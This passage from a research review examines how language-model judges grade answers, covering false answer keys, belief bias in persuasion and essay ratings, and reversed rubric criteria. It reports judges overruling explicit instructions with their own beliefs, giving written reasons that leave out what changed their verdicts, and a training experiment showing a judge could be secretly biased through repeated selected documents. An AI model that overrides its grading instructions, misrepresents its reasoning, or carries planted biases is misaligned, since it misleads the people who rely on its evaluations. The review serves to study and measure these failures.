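| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
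| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct prompt removed about a third of the gap for random swaps but hardly any of it for plausible ones. Some of GPT-4o's failures therefore look like reasonable guesses that an absurd reference was a mistake, and a warning can correct those guesses. But most of the gap remained even with an instruction in capital letters that only the reference counted. The worked examples helped even less and slightly widened the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets.

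Chain of thought narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on every dataset, but widened it for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. The result on SciQ is especially bad, because a gap of 66.2 means that GPT-4o was right at most 33.8% of the time with swapped references. A judge that accepted only answers that were both true and matched the reference would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must also have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

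To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from random swaps where GPT-4o was right under the standard prompt but wrong with chain of thought. In all 50, it overruled the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the mistake and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate wrong. The 50 examples show how chain of thought can do harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because Lee and colleagues chose only cases where the verdict had got worse.

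This seems to conflict with the improvement in the Qwen3 reasoning models, but those models had been trained to reason at length, while GPT-4o was told to write at most five bullet points. Writing more gives a judge more opportunity to recall both the instruction and the true answer, and training may affect which has more influence on its grade.

The grading prompt can matter as much as any of these remedies. With another prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ for random swaps was 74.3.

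### How much the absurd swaps matter

Some of the random swaps are very strange. Lee and colleagues sorted answers into types, and one type covers countries, cities and states, so a question about who won a tournament can end up with a city as its reference. The problem is probably worst on SciQ, where many answers are ordinary nouns that fit none of the types. This may partly explain why the gaps there are so large.

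In practice, an answer key like that would usually result from mixing up two rows of a spreadsheet, and a judge that refused to follow it might be helping its user. The drop from 98.5% to 49.8% is therefore better understood as a stress test than as an estimate of how often GPT-4o would fail with a realistic key.

The failure is smaller with plausible swaps, which are the fairer test, but it persists. GPT-4o rejected 20% to 40% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference, depending on the question set. The gap was 4 to 16 points for GPT-4.1 and 1 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

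A judge can also have a small gap because it grades poorly even with the original references. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a gap of only 4 points on NQ-Open with plausible swaps, but it accepted 36% of the plausible false answers even when the reference was true.

### Newer models

GPT-5, the newest of the thirteen judges, had a near-perfect result on SciQ, which suggests that the problem may have shrunk considerably. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the four pairings on the leading models of 2026.

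*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this case. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. They marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. False solutions made their marks less accurate, so Yeadon and colleagues concluded that the models defer to whatever solution they receive.

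This result is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found, though it sounds like the opposite. The physics answers all came from GPT-3.5 in an earlier study, so nobody had written them to agree with the false solutions. The experiment mostly resembles marking the answer "Shere Khan" against the reference "Bing Russell", where GPT-4o also followed the false reference 92% of the time. It barely tests the case where GPT-4o failed, in which the answer repeats the false reference.

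The newer judges also still used their own knowledge. Even when given false reference solutions, they ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did. If they had only compared each answer with the false solution, their rankings should have matched the human ones less closely. They may have given credit for sound working regardless of the final result, which would be sensible marking but not quite following the reference.

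### Whether a judge should resist a false answer key

The main objection to this line of research is that a good judge *should* resist a false answer key. Most people use a reference answer only to check whether other answers are true.

Real answer keys can contain many mistakes. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that followed the key would penalise models that answered correctly.

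Whether it helps to overrule the key depends on which is more reliable. Let *k* be the probability that the key is right and *j* the probability that the judge's own answer is. If their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the key are

$$k(1-j) : j(1-k)$$

Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the corrected MT-Bench questions correctly, while about 62.5% of the original reference answers were sound. If the judge's errors were independent of the errors in the references, the judge would be right in 77% of its disagreements with them. But if the references were 97% accurate and the judge 90% accurate, the references would be right in 78% of the disagreements. These numbers are only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, since both the judge and whoever wrote the reference can get a hard question wrong.

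Judges are worst at marking the questions they would get wrong themselves. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written itself and 0.67 with one written by a human. A judge that habitually overruled the reference would lose most of that benefit. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same danger in judges that answer a question before marking it. If such a judge is confident in a wrong answer, it penalises correct ones.

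Such mistakes can also spread when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or decline to answer. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

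A reference answer can also be incomplete without being false, and a judge that follows it strictly can then underrate correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were factually correct but missing from the references. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Giving judges evidence seems a better remedy than letting them grade from memory.

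Even good evidence may not help a judge that relies too heavily on the reference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for errors in summaries of news articles. When they had both the article and a good reference summary, they appeared to rely mainly on the reference and marked correct sentences as errors.

The objection therefore justifies some resistance to false reference answers, but only when the user wants the truth and the judge is more likely to be right than the reference. It doesn't excuse a judge whose prompt explicitly restricts it to the reference. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs the judge not to rely on external knowledge, but many prompts are less clear. One in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) asks whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference". When the reference is false, no answer can be both, so a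 judge that rejects every answer is following its instructions.

### Overruling the key and reporting a problem with it

A judge that suspects the reference answer is wrong can also report its suspicion, which avoids most of the dilemma. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can respond when its sources of instructions conflict: stop and ask the user, go ahead but mention the conflict, or go ahead as if there were no conflict.

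Lee and colleagues' standard prompt allowed only the third of these, because the judge had to reply with only one letter. Anyone who saw GPT-4o's "incorrect" for Bing Russell would assume the answer had failed to match the reference. With chain of thought, GPT-4o did write that the reference was wrong, but a program that collected only the final letter would have discarded that comment.

When a judge openly disagrees with a reference answer, it can reveal an error in the reference. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of memory for long conversations, describes a question whose reference answer had an inconsistent weekday. Two human graders followed the reference and marked a correct answer wrong. The model judge checked the conversation, marked the answer correct and explained the error in the reference. A reader could check that explanation because the evidence was in the judge's prompt, but this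 is harder when a judge relies on memory.

Judges also sometimes overrule the reference when nobody has planted a false one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed that it was about the cast of the 2003 film. The candidate answered about the characters in the story instead, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer. The verdict was arguably fair, but nothing in it showed that the judge had departed from the reference.

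Researchers can also ask a model to check the key before grading begins. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were in fact invalid. But only about one of the roughly 30 invalid questions had a wrong answer in the key, and nearly all the others had problems with the automatic grading. The result is encouraging for finding faulty questions in general, but it provides very little evidence of how well a model can find wrong answers in the key.

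## Rating persuasion, essays and debates apart from their conclusions

People also use judges to rate essays, speeches and arguments, where there is no answer key and the objective is to assess how well someone argues, whatever their position. *BiasScope* lists "fallacy-oversight bias" among the known faults of judges, in which a judge checks whether a conclusion is correct and overlooks the bad reasoning behind it. Zahraei and colleagues tested for a very similar fault in a study published in July 2026.

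### Ratings of one-sentence claims

Zahraei and colleagues' dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, or about 22 per claim. Of the claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, a category that includes offensive stereotypes. Arguments for opposing positions have matching structures, so they differ in little besides the position. Fifteen models rated the persuasiveness of the arguments from 1 to 7. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed.

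The simplest arguments are bare assertions, such as "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19." The judge gave this sentence 1 out of 7 and called it dangerous and scientifically unfounded. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" a 6 and praised its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus". Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

To measure this across many claims, Zahraei and colleagues subtracted the average score of the original claims from the average score of the negated versions. A judge that rated only the rhetoric should have a gap near zero. These are the gaps for harmful claims with the first version of the prompt:

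| Judge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | +2.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.78 |

All fifteen models favoured the negated versions. The largest average gap in the study was about 3.4 points, which is more than half the range of the scale. The 5-point gap in the bleach example is much larger than that.

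Both versions of a bare assertion deserve a 1, the lowest possible score, so this test can only reveal undeserved credit for claims the judge believes. Fuller arguments can reveal undeserved criticism of claims the judge rejects. Zahraei and colleagues report that some well-crafted arguments against the models' beliefs scored only 1 or 2, while bare assertions that matched those beliefs scored 6 or 7.

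### The judges' explanations and instructions

Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations that eight models wrote when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases, the model invented specific evidence. For example, it rated "Vaccines do not cause autism" persuasive by citing National Academy of Sciences studies that the sentence doesn't mention. In 11%, it appealed more vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the remaining 88%, it wrote that evidence was missing but gave a high score anyway. One model gave a 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act", calling it a "generally accepted truth" while acknowledging that it "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration".

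These are percentages of the failures, so they don't show how often judges fail. They count against selective scrutiny as the main explanation, because these judges found the fault they were supposed to look for. A lower threshold for believable claims fits better. But a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of what determined its score. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled as new over ones labelled as old, and their written reasons could leave out the label that had changed the verdict.

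None of the four prompts removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Telling judges to set their agreement aside made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make about half of the conditions slightly worse by chance, so this figure is better evidence that the instruction did little than that it backfired. For one model, Tulu 3, the gap on harmful claims barely changed, staying between 2.38 and 2.48 points with all four prompts. Lee and colleagues swapped reference answers and found that explicit instructions also failed to remove most of the effect.

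### Fact-checking, essay quality and debates

Zahraei and colleagues then tested seven models on three other tasks, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes.

- **Fact-checking.** The judge received an authoritative document that supported a claim, and had to assess the claim from it. The researchers measured how often the judge's belief overrode the document, over 11,200 judgments.
- **Essay quality.** The judge rated well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. This produced 16,800 ratings.
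- **Debate.** Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false side. The researchers swapped the order of the speakers to rule out position bias, and collected 8,400 ratings.

Four models have published figures for all three tasks:

| Judge | Belief overrode document (misinformation) | Change in essay score for a harmful conclusion | Advantage for the true side in debate (harmful claims) |
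|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | −3.40 | +2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | −2.76 | +2.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | −0.24 | +0.62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 19% | −0.76 | +0.36 |

A judge's result on one task poorly predicts its result on another. Llama overrode the documents almost as often as Gemma did, but it barely marked essays down for their conclusions. GPT-4o mini followed the documents much more often than Llama did, but its essay scores depended much more on the essays' conclusions.

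The fact-checking result is the hardest to count as an error. A good fact-checker shouldn't accept a false claim just because one document supports it, so the task is ambiguous in the same way as one with a false answer key. The essay and debate results are more troubling, because the conclusion should have little effect on how a judge rates the writing of an essay or the delivery of a speech.

Asking judges to explain their reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. As with the instruction to ignore agreement, that share is no higher than chance would produce. But some individual changes were large. The advantage OLMo gave the true side in debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points when it had to reason explicitly, and its reasoning cited factual accuracy rather than the quality of the speeches. This is the most extreme case in the study, but it resembles how GPT-4o used its chain of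 thought to overrule reference answers.

### When the bias appears in training

Zahraei and colleagues looked for the origin of the bias in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its later training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example responses. In the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. In the third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earned rewards for answers that a program could check. Averaged over the four prompts, the gaps after each stage were:

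| Version | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +1.88 | +2.43 |
| After DPO | +2.40 | +3.24 |
| After reinforcement learning | +2.41 | +3.17 |

More than three quarters of the final gap was already there after the first stage. DPO then widened it considerably, and the last stage hardly changed it.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the cause is the training data rather than the training method, because the gap remains through all three stages. That may be right, but each stage changed both the data and the method, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the bias came from pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that some of the bias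 could come from that phase. It found systematic value differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and traced the differences to the pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data.

Zahraei and colleagues also counted examples in two public datasets for safety training. One of them, WildGuardMix, has 157 examples in which a model should refuse a claim of white superiority and none in which it should refuse a claim of Black superiority. The judges' ratings had a similar asymmetry. Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7, citing its "moral high ground", but gave the same sentence about white people a 1 on the grounds that it "perpetuates racism". The match suggests that the training data may contribute to the asymmetry in ratings, but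 it's only a correlation. Training the same model on a balanced version of the data would test this directly.

### Training a judge on an invented person

The strongest evidence that belief changes ratings comes from an experiment about a fictional person, "Dr. Soriel Anvik". Zahraei and colleagues wrote biographical documents about him, then trained one version of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him. Both versions then rated the persuasiveness of arguments about him.

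After the positive training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After the negative training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1.

The averages are smaller than these examples suggest:

| Training | Arguments praising Anvik | Arguments criticising Anvik |
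|---|---|---|
| Positive documents | about +1.2 | about −1.1 |
| Negative documents | −1.73 | +1.32 |

These averages come from different prompts and include arguments of different strengths, so they aren't precise enough to show which training had the larger effect. In the examples, "is smart" scored 1 before training and "is compassionate" scored 7, although both are unsupported claims about a stranger. The prompts may have differed, or the model's ratings of such sentences may be erratic. Either way, the averages are a better guide than the changes of 5 or 6 points in these examples.

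The training was also very repetitive. The model went through the positive documents 40 times and the negative ones 500 times, for a total of about 418,000 readings of negative documents. The effect was already present after 100 passes, but that is still far more repetition than most facts would receive in ordinary training. Zahraei and colleagues warn that someone could secretly bias a judge by training it on a small amount of selected text. The experiment supports this warning only for a small set of documents repeated many times.

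Heavy training can damage a model's general abilities, but damage alone wouldn't explain why a judge favours praise after reading praise and criticism after reading criticism. A damaged judge might instead give everything higher scores, or score at random.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. A model that has processed "Anvik is honest" thousands of times may score the sentence higher because the wording is familiar, even if it doesn't otherwise treat the claim as true. Researchers could test this with documents that repeat the praise and refute it each time. The score for praise should still rise if familiarity is the cause, but fall if belief is.

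### Whether truth is part of being persuasive

The main objection to the whole study is that a true claim may really be more persuasive than a false one. Persuasion depends on readers as well as on rhetoric. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, found that readers' prior beliefs mattered more than the language of an argument. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found that 840 UK adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes. A judge might therefore reasonably predict that more readers would accept "bleach cannot cure COVID-19" than the opposite.

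People hardly agree on what is persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), human raters' agreement on persuasiveness was 0.188, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but the overall rankings of the debaters were stable. This suggests that average human ratings are a usable standard, though a single person's rating of a single argument is not.

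Three findings count against this objection. Human raters presumably also believed that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, yet they gave both sentences a 1. A sentence doesn't persuade readers of something they already believe. The bias also persisted when the prompt told judges to ignore whether they agreed, and it appeared in ratings of essay quality, where "persuasive" was not the criterion.

The invented-person experiment answers some objections but not others. In the original claims, truth is correlated with other features. For example, the negated version of a harmful claim is usually kinder or more cautious, and a judge might prefer it for that reason. With Anvik, the same sentence about the same person received different scores after different training, so the wording can't explain the difference. Anvik is also invented, so the result can't come from the model detecting what is true.

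But the experiment doesn't show that the judge misunderstood the word "persuasive". The documents are the model's only information about Anvik, so a judge that takes "persuasive" to mean "likely to be true, as far as I know" would change its ratings in the same way. That would be the wrong standard when the prompt asks only about rhetoric, but the judge wouldn't be confused about the argument.

Models' ratings of persuasion also differ from people's for reasons other than belief, so a judge without belief bias could still rate persuasion poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments with whether arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The disagreement depended on how people had constructed the arguments, not on the type of claim. Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and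 less to novelty and emotion.

### Whether larger models do better

Most of the models Zahraei and colleagues tested are small and no longer current, so the results may not apply to the judges used in late 2026. But the gaps didn't shrink with model size. Gemma 2 had almost the same gap with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, and Qwen2.5 had a larger gap with 32 billion than with 7 billion. DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest model in the table, had one of the widest gaps.

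*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less affected by the order and length of answers. Swapping the order changed 32% of a very small Qwen3 model's verdicts, but only 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Greater ability may not reduce belief bias in the same way.

Using a larger model as the judge could even make the problem worse. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal questions after reading arguments about them. The larger models were much harder to persuade, apparently because they relied more on their own analysis. That helps when a judge has to decide who is right, but a judge rating how well each side argued should set aside its own analysis of the case.

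### Moral and political views in other judges

Users sometimes want a judge to penalize an essay for its conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) collected 100 ordinary argumentative essays and 190 that promoted harmful views such as racism. On a scale from 1 to 6, Llama 3.1 8B gave the ordinary essays an average of 4.83 and the harmful ones 2.99. Older scoring programs, trained on essays marked by humans, rated the harmful essays slightly higher than the ordinary ones. This suggests that the harmful essays were no worse by the usual standards of writing, and that Llama marked them down for what they argued.

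Zahraei and colleagues would call this penalty a bias, but Kim, Kang and Kim think it should be larger. When they told the judges to consider discrimination, hate speech and ethics, Llama 3.1's average score for harmful essays fell from 3.15 to 2.12. A school could reasonably prefer either approach, but the judges had already applied a penalty without being asked. A standard rubric that didn't mention harm didn't reliably remove the penalty either. It narrowed the difference between ordinary and harmful essays for two models and widened it for the other two.

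Judges also take sides on questions that have no agreed answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) asked five models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. When asked directly and offered a neutral option, the models often took it. The same models then judged pairs of short arguments for the two sides, with the option of a tie. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models judged arguments than when they were asked directly.

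A judge may pick a winner because one argument is better, so the choice alone doesn't show bias. When the judges scored each argument separately, they often gave two well-argued sides the same score. But some of their preferences were consistent. In moral dilemmas they often favoured saving more lives, and on matters of taste they took positions such as promoting vegetarianism.

Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated and which one judged. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in 62–65% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8–11%, whichever models were debating. The researchers see this as a sign that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the arguments. But the result could equally come from a response bias towards or against declaring ties, because the number of ties doesn't show which side a judge favours when it does choose one.

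In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a language model judge rated arguments that contradicted the debaters' prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments that agreed with them. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, this is the opposite of belief bias, but the study does not establish how much the judge's own beliefs influenced its ratings.

According to the University of Zurich, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models evaluate texts on 24 controversial topics and found biased judgments only when the models were given the source or author. This is evidence against a general tendency to mark down positions a model disagrees with. However, the models had written the texts themselves, and the texts may have been milder than the stereotypes and health myths in ConvinceQA.

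For political subjects, judges may also misplace the neutral point. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. With positive scores for the left and negative scores for the right, the averages were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges could tell the responses apart, but they placed the balanced one left of centre. Since there was only one balanced response, it may really have leaned left.

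*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible, authoritative and objective than right-leaning ones. Those ratings could reflect real differences between the outlets as well as political preference.

One precaution is to combine judges with different views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, partly because earlier research had found different political tendencies in them. Combining judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting doesn't reliably improve verdicts, because judges tend to make the same errors. Most leading models seem to lean left of centre, so a panel of them could agree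 closely and still share a bias.

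## What judges do when the criterion is reversed

A reversal test keeps the response the same and reverses the criterion. If a judge passes a response because it names the right drug, it should fail the same response when the criterion forbids naming that drug. A judge that gives the same verdict under both criteria must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which.

A judge that answered at random would pass about half of all reversal tests, so a judge also has to keep its verdict when only the wording of the criterion changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to respond to relevant edits and ignore irrelevant ones.

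Reversed criteria also occur in ordinary grading, because many rubrics subtract points for faults. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics, gives the example "fails to give the user accurate information". A response that correctly warns against smoking does not meet this criterion. If a judge marks the criterion as met because the response is good, the response wrongly loses points.

### Reversed medical criteria

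Bagaria and colleagues used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with criteria written by clinicians and responses from two models, Gemma and Llama. Another model rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, a small 2024 model called Qwen2.5 7B, reversed its verdict to match for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the Llama responses.

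These figures may not mean that the judge ignores its criterion, because it also often failed when the researchers kept the criterion and changed the response. For 493 criteria, a model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the right verdict on both in only 37.7% of cases.

| Judge's two verdicts | Response reversed | Criterion reversed (Gemma) | Criterion reversed (Llama) |
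|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as required | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Changed the wrong way | 17.8% | not counted | not counted |
| Passed both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Failed both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Random guessing would put 25% of pairs in each row of the first column. The judge got about 60% of individual verdicts right, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the test responses may have been faulty, but a judge this weak would do badly on a reversal test whatever its priors were.

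The failures also don't look much like belief bias. A judge that approved of sound medical advice regardless of the criterion would often pass the same response under both versions of the criterion. This judge passed 8 of the 1,000 Gemma responses both times, and its pass rates would have produced about 7 if the two verdicts were unrelated. For Llama, the figures are 31 and 29. In nearly all the failures, the judge rejected the response both times, and many of those rejections may have been correct.

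### Reversals that are not exact opposites

Suppose the original criterion is "names a correct starting dose" and the reversed one is "names an incorrect starting dose". A response that doesn't mention a dose meets neither criterion, so a judge should fail it both times. The verdict has to change only if the reversed criterion is the exact opposite of the original, as "does not name a correct starting dose" would be.

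This probably explains many of the double rejections. When a model had written the responses with the criterion in view, the judge passed about half of them. With ordinary responses, which may never mention the subject of the criterion, it passed only 9% for Gemma and 19% for Llama. The researchers confirmed that the meaning had been reversed, but a response could still meet both versions or neither. The 16.8% and 32.2% therefore can't be read as the share of cases the judge got right.

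Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges pairs of exactly opposite questions. The judges were asked whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic, with similar pairs for truthfulness, grammar and whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal. A judge should answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. Qwen2.5 7B, the judge that Bagaria and colleagues used, contradicted itself on 16.7% of pairs. It therefore answered most pairs consistently, though these tasks were also simpler than the medical ones.

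GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of pairs and GPT-5 mini on 5.7%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini the same questions again, its answers disagreed only 0.8% of the time, so chance explains few of these contradictions.

Belief about the text can't easily explain these contradictions either. A judge that relied only on its own opinion of whether a text is toxic would say yes to one question and no to the other, as it should. Response bias better explains the contradictions of some judges. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, often answered no to both questions.

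The judges' explanations could change to fit the answer. When GPT-5 was asked whether a response about stealing from a charity gave usable guidance, it answered no because the response was vague. When asked whether the same response *avoided* giving usable guidance, it again answered no, this time because the response described a specific tactic.

Judges can also misread a negation. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer support conversations, one judge correctly identified the relevant behaviour but then applied a negated rule the wrong way round. Agreement with the correct verdicts fell much further for negated rules in Korean than for the same rules in English, and the judge's beliefs about good support don't explain this difference. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), judges answered questions about what a picture contained, then the same questions in negated form.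 Their answers should always have changed, but Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer 77.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 40.7%.

Newer judges do respond when the objective changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges assess the same records of agents' actions under a strict safety policy and then a lenient one. The four main judges, which included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The judges were clearly using the policy, though this doesn't establish that each of those verdicts should have changed, and a relaxed policy is easier to follow than a reversed one. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation.

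### Criterion fidelity

Asking the judge to choose between two outputs avoids the problem of inexact opposites. If one criterion favours the first output and its reversal favours the second, the right choice has to change. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar built a test on this principle and called the property it measures *criterion fidelity*.

The test groups questions into families of four. One family concerns the writer Loretta Graziano Breuning and two short biographies of her. Both are true and give the same occupation, but one says that she worked in happiness and the other in management. The judge chooses between them under four versions of a rubric:

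1. The base version gives more weight to happiness.
2. A paraphrase says the same in different words.
3. A second paraphrase does so again.
4. The reversed version gives more weight to management.

A judge that follows the rubric picks the happiness biography three times and the management biography once.

For each family *f*, let *b* be 1 if the judge is right on the base version and 0 if it is wrong. Let *p* and *q* be the same for the two paraphrases, and *r* for the reversed version. With *n* families, the main measures are:

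$$\text{base accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f b_f$$

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f b_f\,p_f\,q_f\,r_f$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_f b_f\,r_f}{\sum_f b_f}$$

Fidelity is the share of families in which the judge gets all four choices right. Sensitivity and invariance cover only families in which the judge got the base version right. Sensitivity is the share of these in which it also got the reversed version right, and invariance is the share in which it also got both paraphrases right.

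Uyar ran two tests of 600 families each. BioRubric uses pairs of biographies like the ones above. QA-Key uses factual questions with an answer key, and reverses the criterion by replacing the key with a wrong answer. The judges were Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Uyar showed each judge every pair in both orders and took the candidate with the higher average log-probability across both orders as its choice.

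| Test and judge | Base accuracy | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Invariance | Choice changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QA-Key, Llama | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% | 18.0% |
| BioRubric, Qwen | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 29.2% |
| BioRubric, Llama | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 94.4% |

The QA-Key results are surprisingly good, given how often the judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment failed when the reference answer was false. One likely reason is that those judges could reject both the true answer and the answer that matched the reference. The QA-Key judges had to pick one, so a general reluctance to accept false answers couldn't affect the result. Many of the QA-Key questions also ask for birthplaces and dates, about which small models may have no firm belief.

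Some of the few failures on QA-Key look like belief bias. When asked for the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, Qwen chose the dobra, the true answer, under all four versions and in both orders. It should have switched to the Eastern Caribbean dollar when the key did.

On BioRubric, the large drop from base accuracy to fidelity is less informative than it seems, because fidelity requires four correct choices rather than one. If Qwen had made independent mistakes on 21.7% of all versions, it would have got all four right in 0.783⁴, or about 38%, of families. The actual figure was 49.8%. For Llama, the same calculation gives 28%, and the actual figure was 21.7%.

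Sensitivity is the better measure of whether a judge responds to the reversal. When Llama got the base version right, it correctly switched to the other biography in the reversed version only 42.9% of the time, which is below chance. Belief about the facts can't explain this, because both biographies are true. But a judge might consider one award or book more impressive than another, so the test doesn't rule out every kind of prior.

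### Order effects as a rival explanation

Many of these choices depended on which biography came first, which is the main challenge to a belief-bias reading. A judge that prefers one biography because of its content should choose it in either position. On BioRubric, Llama changed its choice in 94.4% of cases when the order was swapped, although its averaged probabilities still favoured the correct biography more often than not on the base version.

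With a stricter prompt that emphasised following the criterion exactly, Llama chose the first biography even more often, 99.4% of the time, and its fidelity fell from 21.7% to 13.2%. The same prompt raised Qwen's fidelity from 49.8% to 67.0%.

Uyar also examined 50 of each judge's BioRubric failures under the standard prompt. Order effects accounted for 68% of Qwen's failures and 72% of Llama's. Plain failure to follow the criterion accounted for only 30% and 6%, and most of the rest were ties. In the Breuning family, Llama's choice changed with the order of the biographies under all four versions, and after averaging it picked the wrong biography for both the base and the reversed rubric. A fixed preference for one biography would have been right for one of the two rubrics.

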